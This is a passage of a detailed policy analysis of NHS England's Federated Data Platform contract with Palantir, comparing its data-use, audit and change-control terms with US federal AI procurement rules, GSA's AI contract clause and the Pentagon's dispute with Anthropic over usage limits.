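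The personal data clause turned out to contain mostly ordinary duties. Palantir must report a data loss within 24 hours, get NHS England's written consent before it brings in another processor, and delete or return the data at the end if NHS England tells it to. Publishing these terms in 2023 would probably have helped NHS England answer its critics. In January 2024, the patients' group use MY data (2024) wrote that it couldn't find Accenture's contract for work on the platform, and that the published version of IQVIA's contract left out the description of the company's services. The group accepted that IQVIA's work might need some secrecy, but asked NHS England for a full description of the overall service.

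Under clause 22, NHS England consults Palantir about redactions but makes the final decision itself, so Palantir's background alone doesn't explain this secrecy. In the same clause, NHS England accepts that publishing everything will normally serve the public best.

The published 2024 text of NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* still has gaps, including the limit on what Palantir would have to pay after a data breach and all of Schedule 4.1, in which Palantir describes the platform it will supply. Palantir's product information stays confidential until five years after the contract ends, which could be 2036 if NHS England uses every extension. The milestones and "specific targets" in the implementation plan were protected for only three years, until November 22, 2026, so NHS England has one less reason to withhold them.

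### What Palantir may do with the data

Palantir may not store, copy, disclose or use NHS data except as its work under the contract requires, or with written permission (clause 20.2). The contract doesn't authorize it to identify, access or use data on the platform "other than in the course of Service provision" (clause 20.13). It may process personal data only as the contract or a data processing agreement allows (clause 23.5). An engineer repairing a broken feed of ward data may therefore see patients' records, but keeping a copy to try out an idea for another customer would breach all three clauses.

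Clause 23.5 has an exception for processing that the law requires. Palantir must warn NHS England before such processing, unless the law forbids the warning. Parliament could therefore give another department access to the data without amending the contract.

Clause 20.14 bans re-identification. If a Palantir engineer thinks she recognises a man from a coded record because he is 44, lives in a small village and has a rare disease, she may not try to confirm his identity, undo the coding or look for other information that would help. The ban lifts if NHS England asks for the identification as part of the service. This exception is reasonable because hospitals need patients' names to contact them. But the ban therefore stops Palantir only from identifying patients on its own initiative, and doesn't protect them if the health service, or a government directing it, decides to identify them.

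The strongest restriction, clause 16.2, bars Palantir from building a product or service on NHS data or on any "learning or insight" drawn from it. The clause doesn't mention artificial intelligence, but it plainly covers training a model on patients' records and selling that model to somebody else. It doesn't stop Palantir from training a model for the NHS itself, such as one that forecasts how many beds a hospital will need. Other companies' AI can also process the data on the NHS's behalf. NHS England's (2025) processing instructions for a product that checks vaccination records list Microsoft as a supplier of "AI services". Palantir must bind such companies to the same data terms and is liable for what they do.

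Two other provisions leave Palantir some room to learn from the work. Clause 16.2 itself lets the company collect statistics about how people use the service. Under clause 21.7, the confidentiality rules don't prevent either side from reusing "techniques, ideas or know-how" gained during the work, so long as it doesn't disclose confidential information or infringe intellectual property. If nurses keep ignoring a badly placed button, Palantir can move it for all its customers, which is unobjectionable.

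Other cases are harder. Suppose nurses reject the software's suggested patient 30 percent of the time. The percentage looks like a usage statistic, which Palantir may collect, but the records of the patients the nurses chose instead are NHS data, which it may not reuse. An engineer who has studied both will know a good deal about how to rank patients, and she will keep that knowledge. Clause 21.7 lifts only the confidentiality rules, so the ban in clause 16.2 should still apply to anything she learned from the data, though it would be difficult to prove where she learned it.

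The remedies for a breach also differ. If Palantir seriously breached the personal data clause, NHS England could end the contract without compensation. The ban on reuse is in a separate clause, and for most breaches of it, NHS England would first have to let Palantir propose a plan to fix the problem. For example, a company that had built a product on anonymous patient statistics might offer to withdraw the product to keep the contract.

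### Purposes, and who can add one

These clauses confine Palantir to providing the service, so their effect depends largely on what the service is for. NHS England's information governance framework lists five purposes: planned operations, vaccination, coordinating care between services, population health, and the supply of medicines and equipment. NHS England can add a sixth after consulting patient and advisory groups, but Palantir can't.

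By that test, "population health" is hardly a limit, and the contract is even looser. It defines a use case as one of NHS England's "business problems to which the Data Platform is capable of providing a solution." NHS England can send Palantir a brief for new work at any time, and Palantir has ten working days to respond with a draft.

Palantir can't choose the purposes, but it has reasons to encourage more of them. According to the award notice, Contracts Finder's *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2025), NHS England pays for platform services as it uses them. Clause 8 also requires Palantir to report every year on possible improvements, including better integration with other services. These terms will probably lead Palantir to suggest many ways to connect more systems.

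Under the contract, only NHS bodies and organizations that provide health care or related services to them can have a copy of the platform. The Home Office could not sign up, so it would have to get records from an NHS body that had them. This limit may weaken because the government announced in March 2025 that it would abolish NHS England and move its work into the health department. Under clause 36, NHS England can transfer the contract to whatever body takes over its functions, without asking Palantir. Palantir would then have to follow instructions that came directly from a minister's department.

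### Who approves a new join

The contract includes checks on joining data. NHS England must approve every data connector, which is a link between the platform and an outside system. The services schedule of NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* also requires an approval step when data first enters any copy of the platform, and another when one copy shares data with a second. The schedule makes setting up purpose-based access control part of delivering each hospital's copy, so at least on paper, NHS England didn't leave that protection to the product's defaults.

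But NHS England also asked for a lot of record joining. The schedule lists thirteen core capabilities, including "data enrichment", which means adding new data to existing records to inform decisions across several services, and cleaning data until there is "one version of the truth" across the NHS. These written requirements count against the criticism that joining records is a habit Palantir brings with it. None of the thirteen capabilities concerns fraud, and the one that mentions eligibility is for inviting people to vaccinations and other health programs, which also counts against the idea that the product is designed by default to look for suspects.

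NHS England sets more detailed limits in annexes for individual products. The annex for the national ontology names NHS England as controller of all the personal data, Palantir as processor and Amazon Web Services as host (NHS England, 2025). The annex for the national data integration copy of the platform adds IQVIA as processor for the privacy tool (NHS England, 2025). Written instructions for each product are close to what the test requires, since an auditor could compare them with what the software does.

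The annexes for data integration, vaccination records and the ontology refer to data processing agreements dated November 2023, July 2024 and November 2024. These may be three agreements, or a date may be a typo. An auditor would need to know which, because that determines which terms applied.

### Wrong results that aren't defects

Another of the thirteen capabilities is "cohorting", which means selecting a group of people by flexible rules and passing the list to other programs. The NHS uses it to find people who are due a vaccine. A benefits office could use the same function to find people like Maria Reyes, so NHS England's requirements for it matter.

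Under the catalogue of requirements attached to the services schedule, staff must be able to see the rules that define a group and the reasons for including or excluding people, preview a list, and submit it for approval. They must also be able to contact the people on the list, or their carers, and record whether the information about them is correct. If the Michigan agency had met that last requirement and waited for replies, it would have made far fewer false accusations.

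The requirements for forecasts are also fairly demanding. The NHS's early warning system predicts Covid admissions and bed use, and the catalogue requires that users can see what drives a forecast, how much each data source contributed, what share of past results fell within the predicted range, and when the model was missing data. These requirements let a hospital manager judge how far to trust a forecast, but they don't set an error level at which the NHS would stop using it.

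The catalogue leaves the most to interpretation in theatre scheduling. Staff must be able to "actively identify the most suitable patient for a theatre slot," but suitability can be measured in different ways. Suppose a 90-minute slot opens and three invented patients could fill it. Mr. Ahmed has waited 70 weeks for a 60-minute operation. Ms. Brown has waited 5 weeks for an 80-minute operation that her doctor has marked as urgent. Mrs. Clark has waited 30 weeks for a 90-minute operation. Software that ranks by waiting time picks Mr. Ahmed, and software that ranks by urgency picks Ms. Brown. Software that ranks by the share of the slot used picks Mrs. Clark, whose operation would fill 100 percent of it, compared with 89 percent for Ms. Brown's and 67 percent for Mr. Ahmed's.

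The catalogue covers all three concerns, with requirements for alerts about urgent patients without a booking, counts of people who have waited more than 18 and 52 weeks, and a calculation of operating time divided by available minutes. The entry on suitability doesn't rank them or give the engineer an order for the list. A surgeon or booking clerk can overrule the suggestion, and most probably would if Ms. Brown's name were missing, but somebody still had to choose the order.

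Clause 35.3 requires Palantir to follow equality law and to take all necessary steps to prevent unlawful discrimination. The catalogue also calls for tools to compare vaccine uptake by ethnicity, age, gender and local deprivation. These comparisons are useful for measuring who gets a vaccine. A hospital would need a different check, like the one researchers ran on the IRS's choice of audits, to learn whether the software makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

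NHS England's contract with Palantir defines defects to include code that produces "incorrect results" and products that don't do what the specification requires. Software that correctly applies a bad rule has no defect under this definition. Robodebt's division by 26 would not have counted as one, because the arithmetic was right and the department had asked for it. NHS England can withhold a month's service charges, up to a cap, if Palantir misses the minimum on more than half of the performance measures in force, but Palantir could meet all of them while its software applied a bad rule.

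### What a patient can enforce

Patients benefit from many of these clauses but can't enforce them. Clause 43 lets only certain outside beneficiaries, such as hospitals, enforce the contract, and even a hospital needs NHS England's written consent first. Such limits are normal in commercial contracts. Patients still have rights under data protection law. If a patient asks Palantir for her records or for a correction, the company must pass the request to the controller within 24 hours and help the controller respond.

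The controller also holds the right to audit. Under clause 23.10, NHS England or an auditor of its choice may inspect how Palantir processes the data, and Palantir must keep records that demonstrate its compliance. This is useful for catching unauthorized access. If NHS England reads the logs every month, as it says it does, it should notice an engineer who opens data she isn't allowed to see. The clause is much less useful when NHS England itself makes the mistake, as when it misdescribed who had access to identifiable records.

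### Terms that Palantir can change

Clause 17.13 has the most direct bearing on whether defaults carry over from other customers. Under it, Palantir may change its standard platform terms, which govern the use of Foundry, without NHS England's consent. It must meet four conditions:

1. It gives at least three months' written notice, with a full list of the changes.
2. The changes "apply on a uniform basis to all customers for the relevant Cloud Software."
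3. They contain no new indemnities and don't materially shift liability or risk toward the NHS.
4. They aren't so large that purchasing law would require a new competition.

NHS England has six weeks to object if it reasonably believes that a change would do it material harm. The two sides then have three weeks to reach an agreement. If they can't, NHS England may end the contract immediately without paying compensation. It would then have about four weeks before the change was due to take effect, which is a short time to replace a system that hospitals use to plan operations. If NHS England objects but doesn't end the contract, it is unclear whether the change takes effect. Clause 17.13 removes the need for NHS England's consent, but under clause 17.15 a change takes effect if NHS England fails to object in time or agrees later, and in this case it has done neither.

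The second condition prevents Palantir from writing a harsher term for the NHS alone, but it also means the NHS shares its terms with other Foundry cloud subscribers. Armies use Foundry, according to Palantir's Louis Mosley, though some may run it on their own servers or under separate terms. If a military customer's needs led Palantir to revise its standard terms, the revision could apply to English hospitals on three months' notice. So could a revision requested by a car maker, and Palantir has far more commercial customers than it once did.

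The uniformity condition doesn't cover the separate terms for individual hospitals. Palantir can change those too, with the same notice, and NHS England, not the hospital, receives the notice and may object.

Changes to the software are more likely to affect patients than changes to the legal terms. Clause 5.8 requires Palantir to give three months' notice before releasing new software or an upgrade, but it exempts updates and upgrades to the "Cloud Solution". The only software the contract lists is Palantir's Foundry cloud subscription, so the notice requirement seems to apply to little besides code that Palantir writes specially for the NHS.

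Suppose Palantir adds a feature that suggests links between people who share an address, because fraud investigators wanted it, and turns it on for all customers. A discharge coordinator might then open a patient's file and see the neighbors. The access rules would still hide records she isn't allowed to see, and the NHS could presumably turn the feature off once somebody noticed it, but nobody would have had to warn the NHS in advance. The contract gives defaults a clear route from one customer to another, which is a better reason for concern than shared patents or a shared founding story.

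There are good arguments for the exemption. A supplier that pushes tens of thousands of upgrades a week can't give three months' notice of each, and hospitals want security fixes the same day. Protective defaults would also arrive through these upgrades. The NHS also asked for this arrangement. In May 2023, NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2023) stated that it was buying a platform that the supplier would run as a service. Any cloud supplier would probably want similar terms, whether or not it had worked for an army. A fair compromise would be to exempt fixes and require notice of changes to what users can search, link or rank.

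The main clauses override the platform terms where they conflict, so Palantir couldn't give itself a right to sell patient data by editing its standard terms. The exception for usage statistics is a weak point because clause 16.2 defines it by reference to clause 2.4 of the hospitals' platform terms. Palantir could change how it uses those statistics by rewriting clause 2.4, without amending the main contract.

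### Who owns the data model

Palantir builds and maintains the shared data model, the standard set of definitions and links that every copy of the platform uses. NHS England owns the rights in items that Palantir creates specifically for the contract, which the contract defines to include the database schema (the layout of the data). Palantir owns any software it writes specially for the NHS, including data connectors, but the NHS gets a permanent, free license to use and modify it.

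In an ontology, the objects "patient" and "bed", and the link between them, look like a schema and so belong to the NHS, while a button that assigns a patient to a bed looks like software and so belongs to Palantir. The NHS could keep both after the contract ended, but it would need a system that could run the button, and its Foundry license lasts only for the contract and a handover period.

### Conduct outside the contract

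Clause 5.8(m) bars Palantir from any act "in relation to this Agreement" that embarrasses the NHS or brings it into disrepute and is likely to reduce public trust. That wording excludes the company's work for immigration officers and armies, and its political manifesto, even if they upset patients.

The rule for subcontractors is wider than the rule for Palantir itself. NHS England may make Palantir drop a subcontractor whose conduct damages public trust, "regardless of whether or not such act or omission is related" to the work. The listed subcontractors include PwC and Accenture, so NHS England could have Accenture removed over a scandal in another country, but it would have no such right if Palantir had a similar scandal.

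There are good reasons for the narrower rule, but they also apply to Accenture, so the difference is hard to defend. A company with more than 900 customers can't let each of them judge its work for the others, and a vague clause about public trust would let a minister punish a supplier for its opinions. NHS England can still end the contract at any time without giving a reason, if it makes a termination payment.

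### The scores

The table scores the NHS contract against the released IRS documents, which are mainly purchase notices, order records, contract papers and privacy assessments. It also scores the platform terms that Palantir can change. Those terms are in Schedule 2.6, which has nothing readable below its title in the 2023 release. "Undisclosed" means that the released documents don't show whether the limit exists.

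| Test | NHS contract and its annexes | IRS documents | Palantir's platform terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Permitted purposes | Partial: tight for Palantir, broad for NHS England | Partial: the assessments describe uses, but the 2025 agreement covers the whole price list | Undisclosed |
| 2. Limits on combining data | Partial: NHS England approves each connection, and can approve more | Partial: the assessments name some sources, and tax law limits sharing | Undisclosed |
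| 3. Error targets | Partial: forecasts must show their past accuracy | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| 4. Human decision and appeal | Partial: staff approve lists and can record corrections, but patients can't enforce the contract | Absent on correction: the IRS answered "Not applicable" | Undisclosed |
| 5. Logging and audit | Present: NHS England or its auditor can inspect Palantir's processing | Present: the platform logs access, and an IRS security team gets the logs | Undisclosed |
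| 6. Training and reuse | Present: no outside products based on NHS data | Undisclosed, though tax secrecy law binds contractors | Partial: Palantir may collect usage statistics |
| 7. Control of changes | Partial: no advance notice of cloud upgrades | Undisclosed | Partial: Palantir may revise them on notice |
| 8. Power to stop and leave | Present: NHS England can end the contract at any time, for a payment, and reclaim its data | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

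The IRS column looks worse partly because less of the contract text is public. The released IRS papers describe in detail what the tools can do, including the phone calls and internet addresses they link, but contain little about what the tools may not do. Most of the restrictions in the NHS contract are now public, while the description of the platform is still secret. Section 6103 also binds contractors, so American law imposes some of the limits that a contract would impose in England. However, neither the law nor the released papers specify which score should trigger an audit.

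NHS England could improve several of its scores without renegotiating the contract. It writes the annexes for each product, and under clause 23.14 Palantir has to adopt revised data processing standards after discussing them. The annex for theatre scheduling could state whether urgency, waiting time or filling slots takes priority, and require each hospital to publish how often its staff overrule the list.

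## Government rules for buying AI, and vendors' own limits on use

NHS England negotiated its own restrictions on Palantir, while American civilian agencies get some of theirs from White House memoranda and, since October 2026, from a standard contract clause for AI. These American rules cover data, testing and notice fairly well, but they barely address a system's purpose or how many mistakes it may make.

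### Orders from the budget office

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how federal agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" uses, in which the software's output is a principal basis for a decision that seriously affects someone's rights, safety or access to services. The agency must test the system first, complete an impact assessment, monitor the results, keep trained people in charge and give those affected a way to appeal. The agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

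M-25-22, which covers purchases, directs agencies to write contracts that stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent and that make it easier to change suppliers.

Both memoranda bind only federal agencies, so a vendor has to comply only with what the agency puts in the contract. A federal tool that helped stop a payment like Maria Reyes's would probably count as high-impact, but states run food assistance, so M-25-21 would not bind her benefits office. Federal agencies have been slow to comply, and the IRS was using high-impact AI before it had finished the required assessments.

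A third document concerns "unbiased" models. According to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, President Trump ordered agencies in July 2025 not to buy AI with "ideological biases or social agendas", and in December OMB set out what contractors must document and disclose. The order is mainly about political slant in a chatbot's answers. A test for such slant would not have detected the racial disparity in the IRS algorithm that picked Black taxpayers for audit at about three times the usual rate, because that algorithm didn't answer questions or express political views.

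### A standard clause in three versions

The IRS has ordered Palantir's software through the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue run by the General Services Administration (GSA). In March 2026, GSA published *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause for every AI purchase from the catalogue. It would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The AI could not have refused a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though the vendor would not have had to retrain its model. An agency and a vendor could have agreed on different license terms for a particular order, but the government would have started from the broadest ones. The draft also left out the vendor's standard commercial terms, which catalogue contracts usually include. In *GSA Delays Rollout of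 AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), the law firm Wiley described this omission as almost as noteworthy as the draft's contents.

After industry objected, GSA published a second draft in June. This draft applies the clause only to large language models that process government data, rather than to AI in general, and limits the license to the purposes and scope of each contract. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the official notice of that draft, describes the subject as the "basic safeguarding of data".

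GSA published the final text at the end of September (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It did so through a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its purchasing regulations before formal rulemaking. New contracts have had to include the text since October 19, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. GSA scheduled it for a catalogue update on November 6, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so it may well reach Palantir's existing catalogue contract.

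The table sorts the main terms by what they bind.

| Term | Version | What it binds |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor makes "reasonable efforts" to have the model put accuracy and objectivity first, and the model admits uncertainty | Final | The system's goals |
| The agency may run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and safety | Final | Oversight |
| The agency may suspend the model at any time | Final | Oversight |
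| The vendor reports within seven days any change that materially weakens guardrails, increases bias or makes answers worse | Final | Oversight |
| The vendor reports a material violation within 72 hours | Final | Oversight |
| The clause overrides conflicting terms of service | Final | The buyer's access |
| The system summarizes the steps behind an answer | Drafts | Oversight |
| The vendor may not train models on government data | Drafts | The vendor's reuse of data |
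| The government may use the AI for any lawful purpose | March draft, narrowed in June | The buyer's access |

The oversight terms are useful because the seven-day rule would require a vendor to report some of the kinds of changes that Palantir can make to the NHS's cloud software without notice, though the report could arrive a week after the change. The power to suspend a model is also stronger than in June, when GSA could do so only until the vendor had fixed the problem.

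The one term about goals would be hard to enforce, because a vendor could give wrong answers all year and still show that it made reasonable efforts. No term in the table sets an error rate or limits which records an agency may join. The clause mostly protects the government from its vendors, but someone in Maria's position also needs protection from the agency.

The clause also covers only products in which a large language model is a material feature. That presumably includes AIP, Palantir's product for connecting such models to a customer's data, and probably an IRS agent that summarizes taxpayers' letters, if the agency bought it under a new GSA contract. It would not cover software that matches Maria's records, applies a rule and ranks her 40th on a list without a language model. The Michigan and Dutch systems, which predate chatbots, didn't use one either. M-25-21 defines AI more broadly,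 but Robodebt's division by 26 might fall outside even that definition.

The reactions to the final text collected in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) were mostly about bias. GSA had removed the list of "unbiased AI principles", including a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called the old requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually." But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation wants the government to check for bias, but said she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to exclude vendors whose output they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, thought an official could still try to "force the hand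 of a vendor", though less easily than under the drafts.

### Palantir's objections

Seventy-nine companies, groups and individuals commented on the June draft. Most of the contractors' groups asked GSA to revise it, but Palantir asked GSA to withdraw it (Washington Technology, *Palantir calls on GSA to withdraw draft AI acquisition rule*, 2026). Palantir's lawyers argued that GSA had no authority to make such a rule without Congress, and that the law on commercial purchases forbids demands that go beyond normal commercial practice. They added that the clause would probably stop Palantir from selling its AI products through GSA, so agencies would buy them through other contracts.

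Palantir's better argument to GSA was that its platform runs models other companies train, so holding it accountable for everything those models do was "irrational", according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Nvidia worried instead that the duties would fall on publishers of free models, who never see government data. Both have a point, since the company running a model and the company publishing it can't control what the other does.

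However, a platform company still controls a lot. The June draft used the term "LLM System Integrator" for the firm that chooses a model and adapts it with instructions, data sources and guardrails. In the Reyes case, that firm would decide which records the model reads before it summarizes her file, and whether the summary shows how old they are. Palantir could reasonably be responsible for those choices without being responsible for the model's training. GSA dropped these titles from the final clause, which applies the duties to any subcontractor that handles government data and works on the model's design, deployment or operation. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause.

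Palantir's position here is hard to reconcile with its claim that customers, not Palantir, are in control. When GSA, acting for those customers, tried to write some control into a standard contract, the company predicted that agencies would avoid it. Palantir can object to a badly drafted clause without contradicting itself. But if agencies can avoid the standard clause by using another contract, the terms will depend on which contract the agency and the vendor choose.

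### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Companies that sell general AI models also restrict how customers use them. The usage policies of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, prohibit some kinds of surveillance and require a person to review certain high-stakes decisions. Here the vendor sets limits that the government wants removed, which is the reverse of the usual worry about vendors.

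In February 2026 the US defense department demanded that Anthropic allow its model to be used for "all lawful purposes", as reported in Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, another law firm's note. Anthropic refused because it wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies, including civilian ones, to stop using its products. The government labeled the company a supply-chain risk and removed it from the GSA catalogue, according to Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause*.

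The ban on civilian use didn't last. On October 27, GSA announced a new agreement that gives every federal agency a 40 percent discount on Claude, with no minimum purchase. Wilkinson (2026) writes in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court but appeared to have solid relations elsewhere in government.

GSA published its "any lawful" license about a week after the dispute peaked. Baker Botts argues that the draft clause turned the Pentagon's demand into a standard term for every AI vendor. The two are worded similarly, and GSA dated its draft February 2026, so officials were presumably writing it during the dispute. But no public document shows that the clause came from the Pentagon's demand, and a purchasing agency has ordinary reasons to want a broad license.

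The demand therefore appeared in a civilian draft but probably not in the final clause. Will's list of changes after June doesn't include a return to the broader license. It is less clear what became of the ban on refusals, though that ban would matter less under a license limited to the contract's purposes. The clause now overrides a vendor's usage policy only where the two conflict, but a contract with a broad enough purpose could still create that conflict.

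This route for defense habits to enter civilian government differs from the one Palantir's critics describe. A defense customer made the demand, and the vendor that resisted it had not built its business on military work. An agency could impose the same term on any supplier.

### Who should decide on lawful uses?

The argument for the government's position is largely the one Palantir makes about itself. Officials answer to voters, courts and Congress, while Anthropic is unelected. If a vendor may decide that an investigation is improper, it has a veto over public policy. Its judgment could also be worse than the government's. A filter meant to prevent surveillance might block a benefits office's search for a gang that files claims in stolen names, and the office could appeal only to the vendor's support staff.

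Company limits are also easy to change. In 2020 Palantir refused to work for ICE's deportation arm, but it reversed that decision within five years. An agency that relied on a vendor's policy to protect the public could lose that protection when the vendor's management changes.

The opposing argument is that lawful uses can still be abusive, especially when the law is old. The immigration statute that let ICE obtain Medicaid patients' addresses dates from 1952, before Medicaid existed. Its drafters could not have foreseen that one office could send another a file on millions of patients in minutes. A judge still allowed the sharing of addresses under the statute, despite ICE's earlier policy against using such data. A contract that allows all lawful uses would therefore not satisfy anyone who thinks those patients were wronged.

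"Lawful" also means, at first, whatever the agency's own lawyers think is lawful. The IRS sent taxpayers' addresses to ICE based on its own reading of the tax code, and a court rejected the procedure months later. A vendor's limit can apply before data is shared, when no court is yet involved. *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), a letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, expressed "grave concerns" about changes that included the irrevocable license.

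Baker Botts adds a technical objection. The draft demanded truthful answers, but models often refuse questions because their makers know the models can't answer them reliably. If a caseworker asks a model whether Maria is hiding a partner, the three records it has can't settle the question, so it should decline to answer. A rule against refusals could push it to guess.

Vendors' own limits can also be hard to enforce. A vendor can enforce a usage policy only if it sees how customers use the product or builds the limit into the model. GSA's March draft let vendor staff read government data only when strictly necessary. That restriction is sensible for tax returns and medical records, but it also leaves the vendor unable to tell whether an agency is breaking the vendor's policy. The same draft tried to ban model refusals, the remaining way to enforce it.

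On balance, the government has a better claim than vendors to decide how it uses AI, which is a reason for it to write down the uses it rules out. A license for "any lawful purpose" instead allows every legal use. A vendor's refusal is a crude safeguard, though it may be the only one available until Congress updates the law. A refusal also wouldn't have stopped the tax or Medicaid transfers, because agencies sent those as ordinary files.

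### What agencies and vendors publish

Britain relies more on publication. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments are supposed to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. The record describes the tool's purpose and data, names any outside supplier, and explains which decisions officials make themselves and how people can appeal. Unlike GSA's clause, the standard also covers simpler tools that don't use a language model. But a record only describes the tool, so a department could accurately report that the tool wrongly flags 19,960 honest claimants and keep using it.

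In the United States, a coalition of state and local governments called GovAI puts the questions to vendors instead. To join, vendors must complete a factsheet with 23 open-ended questions about topics such as training data, performance and bias. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the 39 factsheets that companies had submitted by October 2025 and draws on interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored each answer from 1 to 3 using published criteria and settled their disagreements by discussion.

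Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score on this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images" or data "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one factsheets contained no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way to measure performance. Others gave figures that readers could not interpret, such as 90 percent accuracy "based on internal testing".

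Even a true accuracy figure can be useless for judging a fraud-detection tool. At the hypothetical benefits office, where 2,000 of 1,000,000 claims are fraudulent, a program that never flags a claim is 99.8 percent accurate and catches no fraud. The office would need to know how many fraudulent claims the tool catches and how many honest claimants it flags when tested on claims like its own.

The interviews help explain the gaps. GovAI publishes many of the completed factsheets in a searchable registry, and vendors treated them partly as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Some buyers didn't want technical detail. A city finance specialist said, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product would solve the problem. Other officials wanted to know much more about training data, but a public form is a poor way to get that information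 because competitors can read it too.

Kuehnert and colleagues still find the factsheets useful for starting a conversation, because an official can ask about whatever a vendor left vague. That seems right if someone at the agency knows what to ask. The sample includes only companies that had submitted factsheets, and the interviewed vendors had at most 200 employees, so the study may reveal little about how a company of Palantir's size would answer. It also doesn't compare defense-rooted vendors with others. A confidential request under a signed contract might get better answers than a public form, and GSA's final clause lets agencies request some documents on testing.

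In 2023 Palantir and 14 other companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI, covering matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Palantir scored 11 out of 30, or 36.7 percent, against an average of 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

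Palantir's score is weaker evidence than it looks, both for and against the company. Four of its 11 points are for labeling AI-generated images and sound, which many companies earned because they don't make models that generate them. Three more are for things that all or nearly all of the companies did, such as reporting what their models can do, which leaves four points that distinguish Palantir from the rest. Palantir got zero for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but so did ten other companies, and Wang and colleagues say this commitment doesn't suit companies that mostly don't develop models.

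The study measured what companies published, so a company that kept its promises but published little about it would score badly. It also can't support a claim about defense roots, because Adobe, which makes design software, got the same score as Palantir. The study shows more clearly that the commitments came with no way to monitor whether companies kept them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises specify what evidence would prove them kept, and that companies publish it. An agency could put the same requirement in a contract, along with the right to end the deal if the vendor doesn't provide the evidence.

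## Can an agency check the system and leave the supplier?

NHS England has written rights to inspect how Palantir handles patient data and to end the contract. In 2026 it had reason to consider using both. Its inspections missed a mistake in its own paperwork. In November ministers chose to keep Palantir until March 2029 and promised a new tender.

### Who can see identifiable records

Patients' records reach the national platform through the National Data Integration Tenant, where software removes names before passing the data on. (A tenant is one customer's separate area of a shared cloud service.) The data types listed in NHS England's annex for this tenant, *Specific Processing Instructions*, include names, addresses, diagnoses, sexual orientation, ethnic origin and genetic data. The annex limits access to people in the UK but doesn't specify which suppliers' staff can see identifiable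 records.

NHS England did address the point in its *System Level Security Policy (SLSP)* (2025), which it approved on the day it issued the annex, by answering "No" to a question about whether any external users would have administrative access. The same form has a question mark in place of the name of the senior official responsible for information risk, and it leaves audits of the encryption to Palantir. NHS England planned the first penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, for autumn 2025. The annex gives May 2025 as the start of processing, so the tenant may have handled records for several months before that test.

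By June 2026 the "No" was wrong. The mistake became public because the Financial Times saw an internal briefing, which Digital Health News' *Palantir to be granted ‘unlimited access’ to NHS patient data* (2026) summarizes. Until then, anyone working in the tenant had to apply separately for each set of identifiable data. Outside staff had asked for a general "admin" role because these applications were "too inconvenient". The official who wrote the briefing warned of a "risk of loss of public confidence" and recommended limiting how many outsiders could have the role and for how long.

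Besides the three Palantir engineers with administrator rights, NHS England counted 33 engineers from various suppliers with narrower access in mid-June. NHS England has a reasonable case for letting some of them in, because somebody has to be able to fix the platform at any hour and the tenant held only a few datasets, such as those on cancer waiting times. Outside administrators need security clearance and a senior official's approval, which NHS England rechecks every three months.

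Palantir told the Financial Times that its access controls made misuse of the data "technically impossible". That is hard to believe for engineers whose job includes configuring the platform and maintaining its security. The logs would probably show misuse, which is a good protection, but they wouldn't prevent it.

A separate team inside NHS England reads those logs every month. At a June hearing, recorded in the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the MP Martin Wrigley asked whether NHS England was auditing itself. Ayub Bhayat, the official in charge of the platform, answered "Correct" and called this normal. Internal auditing is normal, but three engineers with approved administrator rights would pass such an audit every month, even while the published impact assessment wrongly said that only NHS staff had access.

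Outside reviewers also missed the error. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, and the National Data Guardian, who can advise but cannot investigate or enforce, had both reviewed the assessment. In a July update, the National Data Guardian (2026) accepted that NHS England had explained the discrepancy, but could not independently verify NHS England's view that suppliers need this access for technical reasons. An inexpensive remedy would be for an outsider to compare the list of people with access against the published documents every three months.

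### Do the tools work?

Anyone deciding whether to keep a supplier also needs to know what the supplier has achieved. NHS England's evidence is largely before-and-after comparisons. For example, it reported that hospital trusts using OPTICA, a tool for planning discharges, had cut average delays by 13.58 percent for patients who stayed more than a week.

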